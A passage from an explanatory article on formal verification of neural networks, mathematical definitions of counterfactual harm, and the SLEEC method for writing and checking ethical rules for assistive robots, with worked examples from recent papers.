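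Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a tool could examine them all, but a single kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many to examine one by one in practice. Checking a formula in the logic HyperLTL against a finite system is always decidable, but each further switch between "for every run" and "there is a run" can add another exponential to the computing resources needed. Finkbeiner points out that many requirements of interest have few such switches.

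### How verifiers check a neural network

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called parameters that it learned in training. A typical network of this kind finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not prevent verification. Verification is difficult because of the computation required and the lack of a specification. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* observes, people who could precisely define correctness for a network's task would probably not need a neural network. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat.

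Researchers therefore verify narrower properties. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies local robustness as the most widely studied. Local robustness requires that if the network labels a picture correctly, it gives the same label to every picture within a small distance ε of it, for example every picture in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. A person supplies the right label for the original picture, so nobody has to write a formal definition of, say, a cat, but the proof covers only pictures very close to the original.

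The main method is to calculate limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate it with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method uses only the ranges of y₁ and y₂, which are both −2 to 2, and gives a range of −4 to 4 for z. A more careful method keeps track of the formulas, which simplify to z = 2x₁, and gives a range of −2 to 2. If the specification requires z to be at most 3, the careful method proves that it is, while the simple one returns "unknown". If the tool has no bugs, neither method will approve a false property.

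When the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Fixing whether a unit's input is positive or negative tightens the limits, but each split can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a method that was always fast would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method.

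### The size of verified networks

An annual competition shows what the tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for 25 sets of problems. A tool settles a problem if it either proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit. These are some of the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

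| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Rules about the advice for ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 125 of 200 |
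| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG16 but only 62.5% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply and rescale their own intermediate results, which makes tight limits harder to calculate. The scores also depend on which problems were chosen. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the problems for the small transformers, had removed the easiest cases, while some of the VGG16 problems allowed only one pixel to change.

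The properties in the first two rows are closer to what people mean by safety, and the networks tested on them are tiny. These properties concern physical quantities with exact definitions, such as an aircraft's position. Proving that the advice from ACAS Xu follows a rule does not prove that two planes will miss each other. That requires a model of how the planes move in response to the advice. Sasaki (2026) reports on a separate competition for networks that control a moving system.

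Relying on a verifier's proof also means trusting the verifier. One set of 50 problems in the 2025 competition contained only false properties, with counterexamples that were hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and another tool, CORA, wrongly reported 18 as proved. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. They hope eventually to require the tools to produce proofs that others can check.

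By June 2026, a major practical limit on these tools was the memory of the graphics processors that run them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two processors, which reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% for some wide networks but did not help when the verifier had to split a problem into many cases. One small network that reads handwritten digits had about 1.5 megabytes of parameters, but the verifier's working data took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

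Language models are also hard to check because they accept so many inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query a model and read its answers may, in the worst case, have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. The paper concludes that verification is practical only when the inputs have a compact description, such as a simple grammar, that a tool can analyse as a whole.

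Another approach is to check only certain kinds of properties. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that, according to *Veriphi* (2026), systematically explores the texts that a language model can generate. It handles prefix-closed constraints, which means that if a text satisfies the constraint, so does every beginning of it. "Never print this password" is one example. Once the model has printed the password, no continuation can undo it, so the verifier can stop exploring texts that begin that way. Prefix-closed constraints resemble safety properties in that a violation can't be undone later. "Do not mislead the reader" is not prefix-closed, because a misleading first sentence can become harmless when the next one explains it.

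The 2025 competition included one set of problems inspired by harm from chatbots. It used two collections of sentences, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide whether the sentence is of the relevant kind. The benchmark's creators reworded each relevant sentence in several ways and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions. The verifier had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647, though a counterexample may be a point that matches no actual sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box. Even if all 1,080 proofs had succeeded,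 they would concern only whether a network recognises these two kinds of sentence, not whether the chatbot answers honestly or the person understands the answer.

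## Defining harm in mathematics

Proving that software harms nobody requires a harm criterion, a rule for deciding which outcomes, or which changes to a person's situation, count as harm. Philosophers have not agreed on one. In 2012 Ben Bradley reviewed the leading attempts, called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it. Computer scientists have kept trying to define harm because a verifier can work only with a formal definition.

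### Asimov's First Law in a planner

The First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to build part of this law into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. In one of their examples, someone tells a software agent to bring a disk below 90% full, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

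Their planner accepts two kinds of constraint. `dont-disturb(C)` means that if condition C is true at the start, no action may make it false. `restore(C)` lets the agent make C false for a while, as long as C is true again at the end. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them must compress them again afterwards. A `dont-disturb` constraint takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over `restore`.

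For the disk, C requires every file either to be on the disk or to have a copy on tape. Before adding a deletion to the plan, the planner checks whether it would make C false. If so, the planner can add a step that copies the file to tape, or look for another way to free the space. If nothing works, the agent refuses the order. The constraint is a safety property, like the limit on a drug pump's hourly dose.

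Users still have to list the conditions that matter. The constraints add a baseline, in this case the state of the world when the agent receives its order. If a private file was already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to protect it. This baseline suits the planner because Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent changes the world, so whatever was true at the start would have stayed true without it.

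In a hospital, we can't define harm as a condition that was true at the start becoming false. Suppose the condition is "the patient is alive". If she dies of an incurable disease, the condition has become false, although the software did nothing wrong. If the software delays a cure and she stays ill for another month, it has harmed her, but nothing that was true at the start has become false. To judge these cases, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

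Weld and Etzioni also considered the half of the law about inaction. An agent could try to stop others from violating the constraints, but Weld and Etzioni expected it to tidy up while people were still working, or to neglect its own job to watch for danger.

### Causal models

A causal model uses variables and equations to describe how some facts lead to others. Background variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that calculates its value from the variables that influence it.

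Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Their model has three background variables for each patient, independent of one another:

- whether the patient is robust enough to recover untreated (50% are)
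- whether the patient is resistant to treatment 1 (40% are)
- whether the patient is allergic to treatment 2 (20% are)

The equation for recovery depends on the treatment. An untreated patient recovers if they are robust. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if they are robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 recovers if they are not allergic.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. This lets us work out what would have happened to a particular patient:

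1. Use what did happen to narrow down the patient's background variables.
2. Set the treatment to the alternative.
3. Recalculate the outcome with the same background variables.

If Ann dies after treatment 2, she must have been allergic. We learn nothing from her death about whether she was robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have recovered untreated. If Bob dies after treatment 1, he must have been resistant and not robust, so he would have died untreated too.

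### Harm compared with a baseline action

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition among philosophers, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. They replace "without it" with a baseline action that the user of the formula chooses, and they measure how well off a person is by a number called utility, U:

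*harm = the expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the baseline) − U(actual outcome))*

The expectation averages over our uncertainty about the background variables. The formula takes the larger of the difference and 0, so only losses count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The formula covers one person, and adding up harms to different people raises further problems.

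Let recovery have utility 1 and death 0, and let the baseline be no treatment. The harm of a treatment is then the probability that a patient dies who would have recovered untreated. For treatment 2, the patients divide like this:

| | Allergic (20%) | Not allergic (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust (50%) | 10% of patients: die, but would have recovered untreated | 40%: recover either way |
| Not robust (50%) | 10%: die either way | 40%: recover, but would have died untreated |

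Treatment 2 therefore has a harm of 10% and a benefit of 40%, while Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 30%. Under both treatments 80% of patients recover, 30 percentage points more than without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals this difference in average utility. Software that maximises average utility would therefore rank the two treatments equally.

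Designers can make software prefer treatment 1 by subtracting the harm, multiplied by some number λ, from the utility it maximises. Richens and colleagues tried this with a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. These figures depend on a formula for how the same patient would respond to every dose, which the trials behind the model could not measure.

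### Harm as a cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a causal model too, but they compare outcomes with a level of utility instead of comparing actions with a baseline action. One variable in their model, the outcome variable, describes how things turn out for the person. Each of its values has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also includes a default utility, a level that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

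1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, that alternative would not really have led to anything worse.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The usual test for a cause is to change the action and see whether the outcome changes. Beckers and colleagues also allow us to hold some of the other variables at their actual values while we change the action. This matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first.

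### Two thieves and a drowning soldier

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so comparing his loss with what would have happened otherwise shows no harm, although Alice obviously harmed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It can also arise with software. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed the people there.

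Under their definition, we may imagine that Alice leaves the clubs alone while Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss. If the default is that Bob has his clubs, she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict with a second version of their formula, which counts only effects along chosen paths in the model. Here they count the direct path from Alice to Bob and ignore the path through Eve.

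Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves too much to the person who chooses the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice is unavoidable, and support this using two cases with identical equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob before a more skilled thief can take $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob, who is beyond rescue, to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the first thief harmed Bob, but many would not say that Alice did. A single formula that uses only the equations must classify both cases the same way.

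The more generous test of causation can also assign harm where that seems wrong. In another case from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will kill him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, so the harm is zero compared with attempting a rescue. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, however, we may imagine the rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not shoot. The same step correctly identified Alice as the cause of Bob's loss, but here it means that the soldier survives the imagined rescue, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

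Testing every possible set of variables to hold fixed also takes a great deal of computation. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the models that people need in practice to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt that they will be, since even their simple drug model allows infinitely many doses and outcomes.

### Who chooses the baseline

Alice decides not to give her golf clubs to Bob, who would have enjoyed them. If the baseline for comparison is giving him the clubs, she harmed him, which seems absurd. Richens and colleagues avoid this by making "no gift" the baseline. But if Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the baseline should be handing them over, and keeping them harms him.

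Beckers and colleagues get the same pair of verdicts by changing the default utility. They compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who leaves none in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The actions, equations and utilities are the same, but only the American waiter falls below the default. Both definitions can therefore distinguish harming from failing to help, provided someone has already decided what people are entitled to expect.

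Whether treatment 1 harms anyone depends on what it is compared with. It harms nobody compared with no treatment, but compared with treatment 2, it harms the patients who are resistant, not robust and not allergic, who make up 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of the total.

The assessment of harm also depends on the list of available actions. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him less than hitting the other car would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option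 and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero if the baseline is doing nothing, and a positive harm if the baseline is alerting Bob.

People with something at stake are likely to disagree about such choices. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, an AI system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies, although the system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do. The family compares the system's reading with what a doctor would probably have seen. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy.

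Neither team offers a general rule for choosing a baseline. Both regard this freedom as an advantage, but it is also a risk for verification. Richens and colleagues point out that any action causes zero harm compared with itself. A company can therefore prove that its current software harms nobody by naming that software as the baseline, without learning anything about it.

### A harm that no trial can measure

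Suppose everyone agrees on the definition and the baseline. A large trial gives a treatment to half its patients, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. 60% recover with the treatment and 50% without it. How many patients does the treatment harm, in the sense that they would have recovered only without it?

Call this share *h*. The two recovery rates then fix the size of every other group:

| | Recovers with treatment | Does not recover with treatment |
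|---|---|---|
| **Recovers without treatment** | 50% − h | h |
| **Does not recover without treatment** | 10% + h | 40% − h |

The rows add up to 50% each and the left-hand column to 60%, matching the trial's results. No group can be smaller than zero, so *h* must be from 0% to 40%. Every value in that range fits the trial, so the treatment might save 10% of patients and harm nobody, or save 50% and harm 40%.

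Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves the general result. If a share p₀ of people do well without a change and p₁ with it, the share harmed lies between these limits, and the two rates alone cannot narrow them:

*max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)*

A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely but would not narrow the range between the limits, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The same holds when a company tests two versions of a website. If half of the users shown each version stay, switching everyone from one version to the other could harm anywhere from none to half of all users.

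Harm to a patient is well defined but can't be measured from trial data. A causal model defines it by comparing two runs that have the same background variables but different actions, so a specification could state it as a hyperproperty and a verifier could check it. But a model in which the treatment harms nobody and one in which it harms 40% of patients can both match the trial data exactly. A proof of no harm in the first model would be valid, but we could not determine from the trial whether its conclusion held for the actual patients.

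Richens and colleagues use the same fact to show that software cannot reliably learn to avoid harm from a score based only on what actually happens. They construct two environments with the same recovery rates. Two treatments are equally effective in both, but the first is more harmful in one environment and the second is more harmful in the other. The score ranks the treatments the same way in both environments, so in at least one it fails to rule out the needlessly harmful treatment. They prove that, under mild conditions, every such score has this weakness in some environment, even if the software can train there.

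### Ways to narrow the range

More information about individuals can help. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two groups of equal size. We can calculate the limits for each group and average them. Here are two possible results, both of which match the overall rates of 50% and 60%:

| Recovery in group A, without → with treatment | Recovery in group B, without → with treatment | Share harmed overall |
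|---|---|---|
| 5% → 25% | 95% → 95% | 0% to 5% |
| 10% → 90% | 90% → 30% | 30% to 40% |

In the first case the treatment is nearly harmless. In the second it harms at least 30% of all patients, though doctors could treat only group A, where it harms at most 10%. Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single value only when a test is so informative that everyone in a group would have the same outcome with the treatment, or everyone would have the same outcome without it.

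An assumption can also replace the missing data. If recovering with the treatment and recovering without it are independent, the share harmed is 50% × 40% = 20%. If the treatment never makes anyone worse, the share is 0%. The trial data fit both assumptions, so they cannot show which, if either, is true.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, examine what such assumptions can achieve. They consider software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers and makes her choose from it. The software does harm when she would have been right on her own but is wrong with the list. Their stronger assumption is that removing wrong answers from a list never turns an expert's right choice into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the list leaves out the right answer and the expert would have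 found it alone, and researchers can count such cases using data from experts working without the software. But nobody can test this assumption, because it compares the choices that the same expert would make from two different lists in the same circumstances. A weaker assumption, that shorter lists don't lower experts' average success as long as they contain the right answer, is testable, but it gives only a range for how often harm occurs.

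Simulations avoid the problem because a computer can simulate the same patient twice with the same random numbers, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

When the range stays wide, a specification can limit the upper end of the range instead of the unknown true figure, as Richens and colleagues suggest. This is safe but can be very strict. Under a rule that no treatment may harm more than 5% of patients, doctors could not use the treatment from the original trial unless the blood test gave the first result, even though the treatment might harm nobody. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI system's own estimate of the harm it does.

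### Young's impossibility argument

All these definitions leave people to supply the utilities and baselines. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the argument from information theory that every specification of harm is incomplete.

The argument needs two quantities. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or not, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are, before consulting the specification, whether a situation is harmful. If half of all situations are harmful, it is 1 bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If none are, it is 0. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification,

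*I(O;I) < H(O)*

A standard result is that I(O;I) can never exceed H(O). Young adds that the two can never be equal, so some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch starts from the premise that O is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would determine O entirely, which contradicts this premise, so no specification is complete.

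The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Something can come from outside a specification and still be fully described in it. Suppose a regulator marks 500 chemicals on a list of 1,000 as harmful. The list is external to any program, but a programmer can copy it into a specification. If we pick a chemical at random, the uncertainty about its label is 1 bit, and the copy removes all of it, so I(O;I) = H(O). The theorem also fails if the regulator marks nothing as harmful, because H(O) is then 0 and mutual information cannot be less than 0.

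Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory. A short rule can cover infinitely many cases, however, as the specification of Max does, so harm isn't impossible to specify merely because the world contains far more situations than anyone could list. If there are infinitely many situations, there are more ways to classify them than there are finite specifications. Most classifications therefore have no specification, but this counting argument doesn't establish that harm is among them.

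Young also defines "semantic entropy", which measures how widely people's interpretations of a word vary, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee a match with the truth if this entropy is above zero. To support this, Young argues that I(O;I) must be smaller than H(O) whenever H(O) is above zero. The regulator's list is a counterexample to this as well, since its entropy is 1 bit. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about external reference that others could challenge.

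The abstract of Young's later paper on the foundations of AI safety repeats the conclusion about harm without a new argument. It also mentions a proof that Young (2025) gives in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*. The proof is about a system that has to check whether it has interpreted its own rules correctly when some of the words have two possible meanings. Young shows that this problem is NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks. The result limits how quickly a system can check an interpretation, but it leaves open whether a complete specification of harm exists.

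### New harms and disagreement

Two of Young's observations do not depend on the theorem. One is that people recognise new kinds of harm after they have written a specification. Young mentions bias that was found in algorithms years after their release, and emotional harm, which was a later addition to the ethics of robots. The regulator's list has the same weakness. If the regulator adds a chemical in June, a specification that copied the list in January is out of date. Proofs that relied on it to show that a product was harmless are still valid for January's list, but they do not cover the new chemical. A defender of the software could say that it never caused harm as the specification defined it, but Young rightly regards this defence as making the definition impossible to refute.

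People also disagree about what harm is, even when they agree on the facts. Young's example is a medical system, instructed to minimise harm, that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. Suppose 100 people judge one of these choices and 70 call it harmful. If O is the answer of a person picked at random, its entropy is about 0.88 bits. A specification that describes only the medical facts removes none of this uncertainty, because the facts are the same for everyone who answers. Young's inequality is true here because people disagree, not because their answers come from outside the specification. A longer specification could remove all the uncertainty by recording each person's answer, but the system would still have to choose which patients to treat.

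## Writing rules with the people affected

Every formal definition of harm requires someone to choose a baseline or decide what people are entitled to expect. One way to make these choices is to consult the people concerned and turn their decisions into rules that a computer can check. Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto have developed a method and several tools for this. They call the rules SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Each rule covers what one machine must or must not do in one kind of situation, so a set of SLEEC rules is a partial specification, not a general definition of harm.

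### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, introduced the method with the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. It has five stages:

1. The participants list the principles that matter for this robot, such as privacy, avoiding harm, and autonomy, which means people's control over their own lives.
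2. They choose a proxy for each principle, something that the robot can detect or do. For example, a spoken "yes" can be the proxy for autonomy. They then match the proxies to the robot's capabilities and draft simple rules.
3. They look for ways in which each draft rule could damage another principle.
4. Where two principles conflict, they decide which matters more in that situation and write an exception.
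5. They assess the effects of the longer rule and take it back to stage 3, until nobody has a further concern.

The rule for the dressing robot starts from autonomy. When the user asks for open curtains, the robot opens them. But people outside could see the user undressed, so the participants add an exception for privacy. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why. A refusal might upset the user, so they add a second exception. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. In this situation, the finished rule puts avoiding distress before privacy, and privacy before doing what the user asks.

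Townsend and colleagues want the discussion to include users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, engineers, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. The engineers explain what the robot can do, since a rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that can't recognise them. The discussion can also lead the engineers to add or remove capabilities.

A proxy captures only part of its principle. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that privacy rules do not cover everything that respect for privacy means. Some proxies, such as distress, are also matters of degree, but the curtain rule treats a person as either distressed or not. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes a version of SLEEC rules based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, though someone still has to decide how much distress outweighs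 how much privacy.

### The ALMI robot

ALMI is a mobile robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define two tasks for it: assisting with a pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use it to illustrate the whole process. Two of their rules concern emergencies. In plain English they are:

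```
R2  when the smoke alarm sounds
    then call for help within 2 minutes

R3  when a person is on the floor
    then call for help within 4 minutes
    unless the person does not assent,
    then make no call for 4 minutes
```

Both rules protect the user from harm, and the exception in R3 protects autonomy, with assent as the proxy. The paper is inconsistent about how long the exception lasts. The formal rule forbids the call for 4 minutes, but the discussion of the conflict gives the figure as 3. The following timeline uses the 4 minutes in the formal rule:

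| Minute | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and refuses help | R3: no call until minute 4 has passed |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2: a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline for the call arrives | Calling breaks R3, and not calling breaks R2 |

R2 allows two minutes for the call, so the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds during the first two minutes after the fall. If it sounds at minute 2.5, the robot can obey both by calling between minutes 4 and 4.5. With a 3-minute ban, the rules would conflict only if the alarm sounded during the first minute.

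Calinescu and colleagues propose cutting the ban to 1 minute. If the fall and the alarm happen at the same moment, the robot can then call during the second minute. But the conflict can still arise when the alarm comes first. Suppose the user falls 90 seconds after the alarm and refuses help, and the robot has not yet called. The call is due within 30 seconds, but R3 forbids it for 60. The robot can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, although R2 alone would let it wait.

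The shorter ban can also delay a fire call by up to a minute because someone refused help with a fall. An exception for smoke alarms would solve both problems. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke rule priority when they describe the software that controls the robot, but their revised R3 does not include that priority.

A second fault in R3 is more dangerous. An unconscious person cannot assent, so under the rule silence counts as a refusal, and the robot is forbidden to make the call that the person needs most. After 4 minutes, the rule permits a call but doesn't require one. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. For anyone else on the floor, the robot must call within 4 minutes. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether a person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer.

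Once the participants have agreed on the rules, engineers can check a design of the robot against them. In one design, the robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification tool produced a counterexample in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called after five minutes instead of four. This check compares the rules with a model of the robot, and R3 applies only once the robot detects someone on the floor. If the camera misses a fall behind the sofa, the robot can fail to call without breaking R3.

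### Checking a set of rules

People can easily overlook such faults in a set of dozens of rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called N-Check and a tool that implements it, LEGOS-SLEEC. The tool uses a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

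N-Check translates the rules into a formula whose solutions are timelines that obey every rule. A timeline records which events happen, when they happen, and facts such as whether the user assents. For each check, the tool changes the formula slightly and runs the solver:

| Check | Change to the formula | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Require the event that triggers a rule | No timeline exists |
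| Redundancy | Drop one rule and require the timeline to break it | No timeline exists |
| Over-restriction | Require something the machine should be able to do | No timeline exists |
| Insufficiency | Require a harm that someone has listed | A timeline exists |

The simplest kind of conflict resembles a precondition that no input can meet. If one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids opening them for the first 40 minutes after it, any request makes it impossible to obey both.

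A rule is redundant if the others already guarantee it. Suppose one rule requires a request to open the curtains to trigger a signal immediately, and another requires the curtains to be open within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule requiring them to be open within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. A redundant rule is harmless at first, but it can cause a conflict later if someone changes one rule and forgets the others.

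Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restriction with a robot that must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, and so within 25 minutes of the fall. If the designers want the robot to be able to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes, the solver finds no timeline that permits this.

The test for insufficiency works the other way round, because a solution now shows that the rules allow a harm. Suppose someone lists "the curtains open while the user is undressed" as a harm to prevent. Under the finished curtain rule, the solver finds a timeline in which an undressed and highly distressed user asks for the curtains to be open. The participants must then decide whether this is a fault or the compromise they intended.

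R2 and R3 would pass the simple conflict check, because each can apply without trouble at other times. N-Check therefore also searches for a history after which a conflict is inevitable, because an event must happen within some period but other rules forbid it throughout that period. In the ALMI timeline, the call must happen between minutes 1 and 3, but the ban lasts from minute 0 to minute 4. The method does not cover conflicts that arise without directly blocking a required response, so passing this check does not prove that the rules are free of conflicts.

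### Tests of the method

Feng and colleagues carried out the first large test in 2024. It covered nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a tree-disease drone and software that checks contracts about personal data. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for these systems. They reviewed the rules by hand, and LEGOS-SLEEC then analysed each set in less than a minute.

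The abstract reports 62 problems, but the paper's results for the nine systems add up to 68 (38 cases of insufficiency, 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restriction), and its record of repairs adds up to 63. Every set of rules failed to prevent at least one listed harm that its writers agreed was relevant. The writers dismissed another six warnings as spurious, sometimes after long discussion. One question was whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. Adding a rule was the most common repair, at 60% of the changes.

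All eight participants were authors of the paper, though other authors had developed the tool. The problems they found in their own rules are good evidence that the checks catch mistakes that careful review misses. The test is weaker evidence that the tool is easy to use, and it does not show how well a patient or carer outside the project would understand the results.

The solver also treats event names as meaningless labels. A person can see that a robot with a low battery cannot mute its notifications and warn the user at the same time, but the solver detects this conflict only if someone states it. In Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, an AI model suggested 103 such relations for the same nine systems, and reviewers accepted 53. With these added, the solver found 13 more problems, including six rules that could never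 apply without breaking another rule.

Later work has tried to make the results easier to understand. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) shortened the tool's reports after users complained about irrelevant details. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all fixed problems faster with the new version than with the old one, although its autocomplete also saved them time. The paper reports 40 problems in the original 233 rules, so the published counts differ widely.

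In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) added an AI model that explains each conflict in ordinary language and proposes two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each used it to fix all four faults in a set of rules, one group in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, each group fixed two of four faults within the 25-minute limit. Both groups used the AI model first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference, though practice should have helped them the second time. A repair can also resolve a conflict badly, for example by deleting the rule that protected the patient instead of the rule that contradicted it.

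Other researchers enforce the rules while the robot is running. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, and refined them with outside experts. Separate software monitors the robot and changes its behaviour when a rule requires it. In simulation and on a real robot, the software kept the robot within the rules with negligible delay. People could also add or remove rules without rebuilding the system.

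One of the nine rules shows how much the order of exceptions can matter. If a patient stops exercising too early, the robot first encourages them to continue. If it has already done so, it asks on a screen how they are and what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues put the check for physical problems after the encouragement to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. A patient in moderate pain might prefer the opposite order, which the enforcement software would carry out just as faithfully.

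### People and harms missing from the rules

In the insufficiency check, the solver searches only for harms that someone has listed, so a clean result means only that the rules prevent those harms. Mutation tests also cannot reveal a requirement that everyone forgot.

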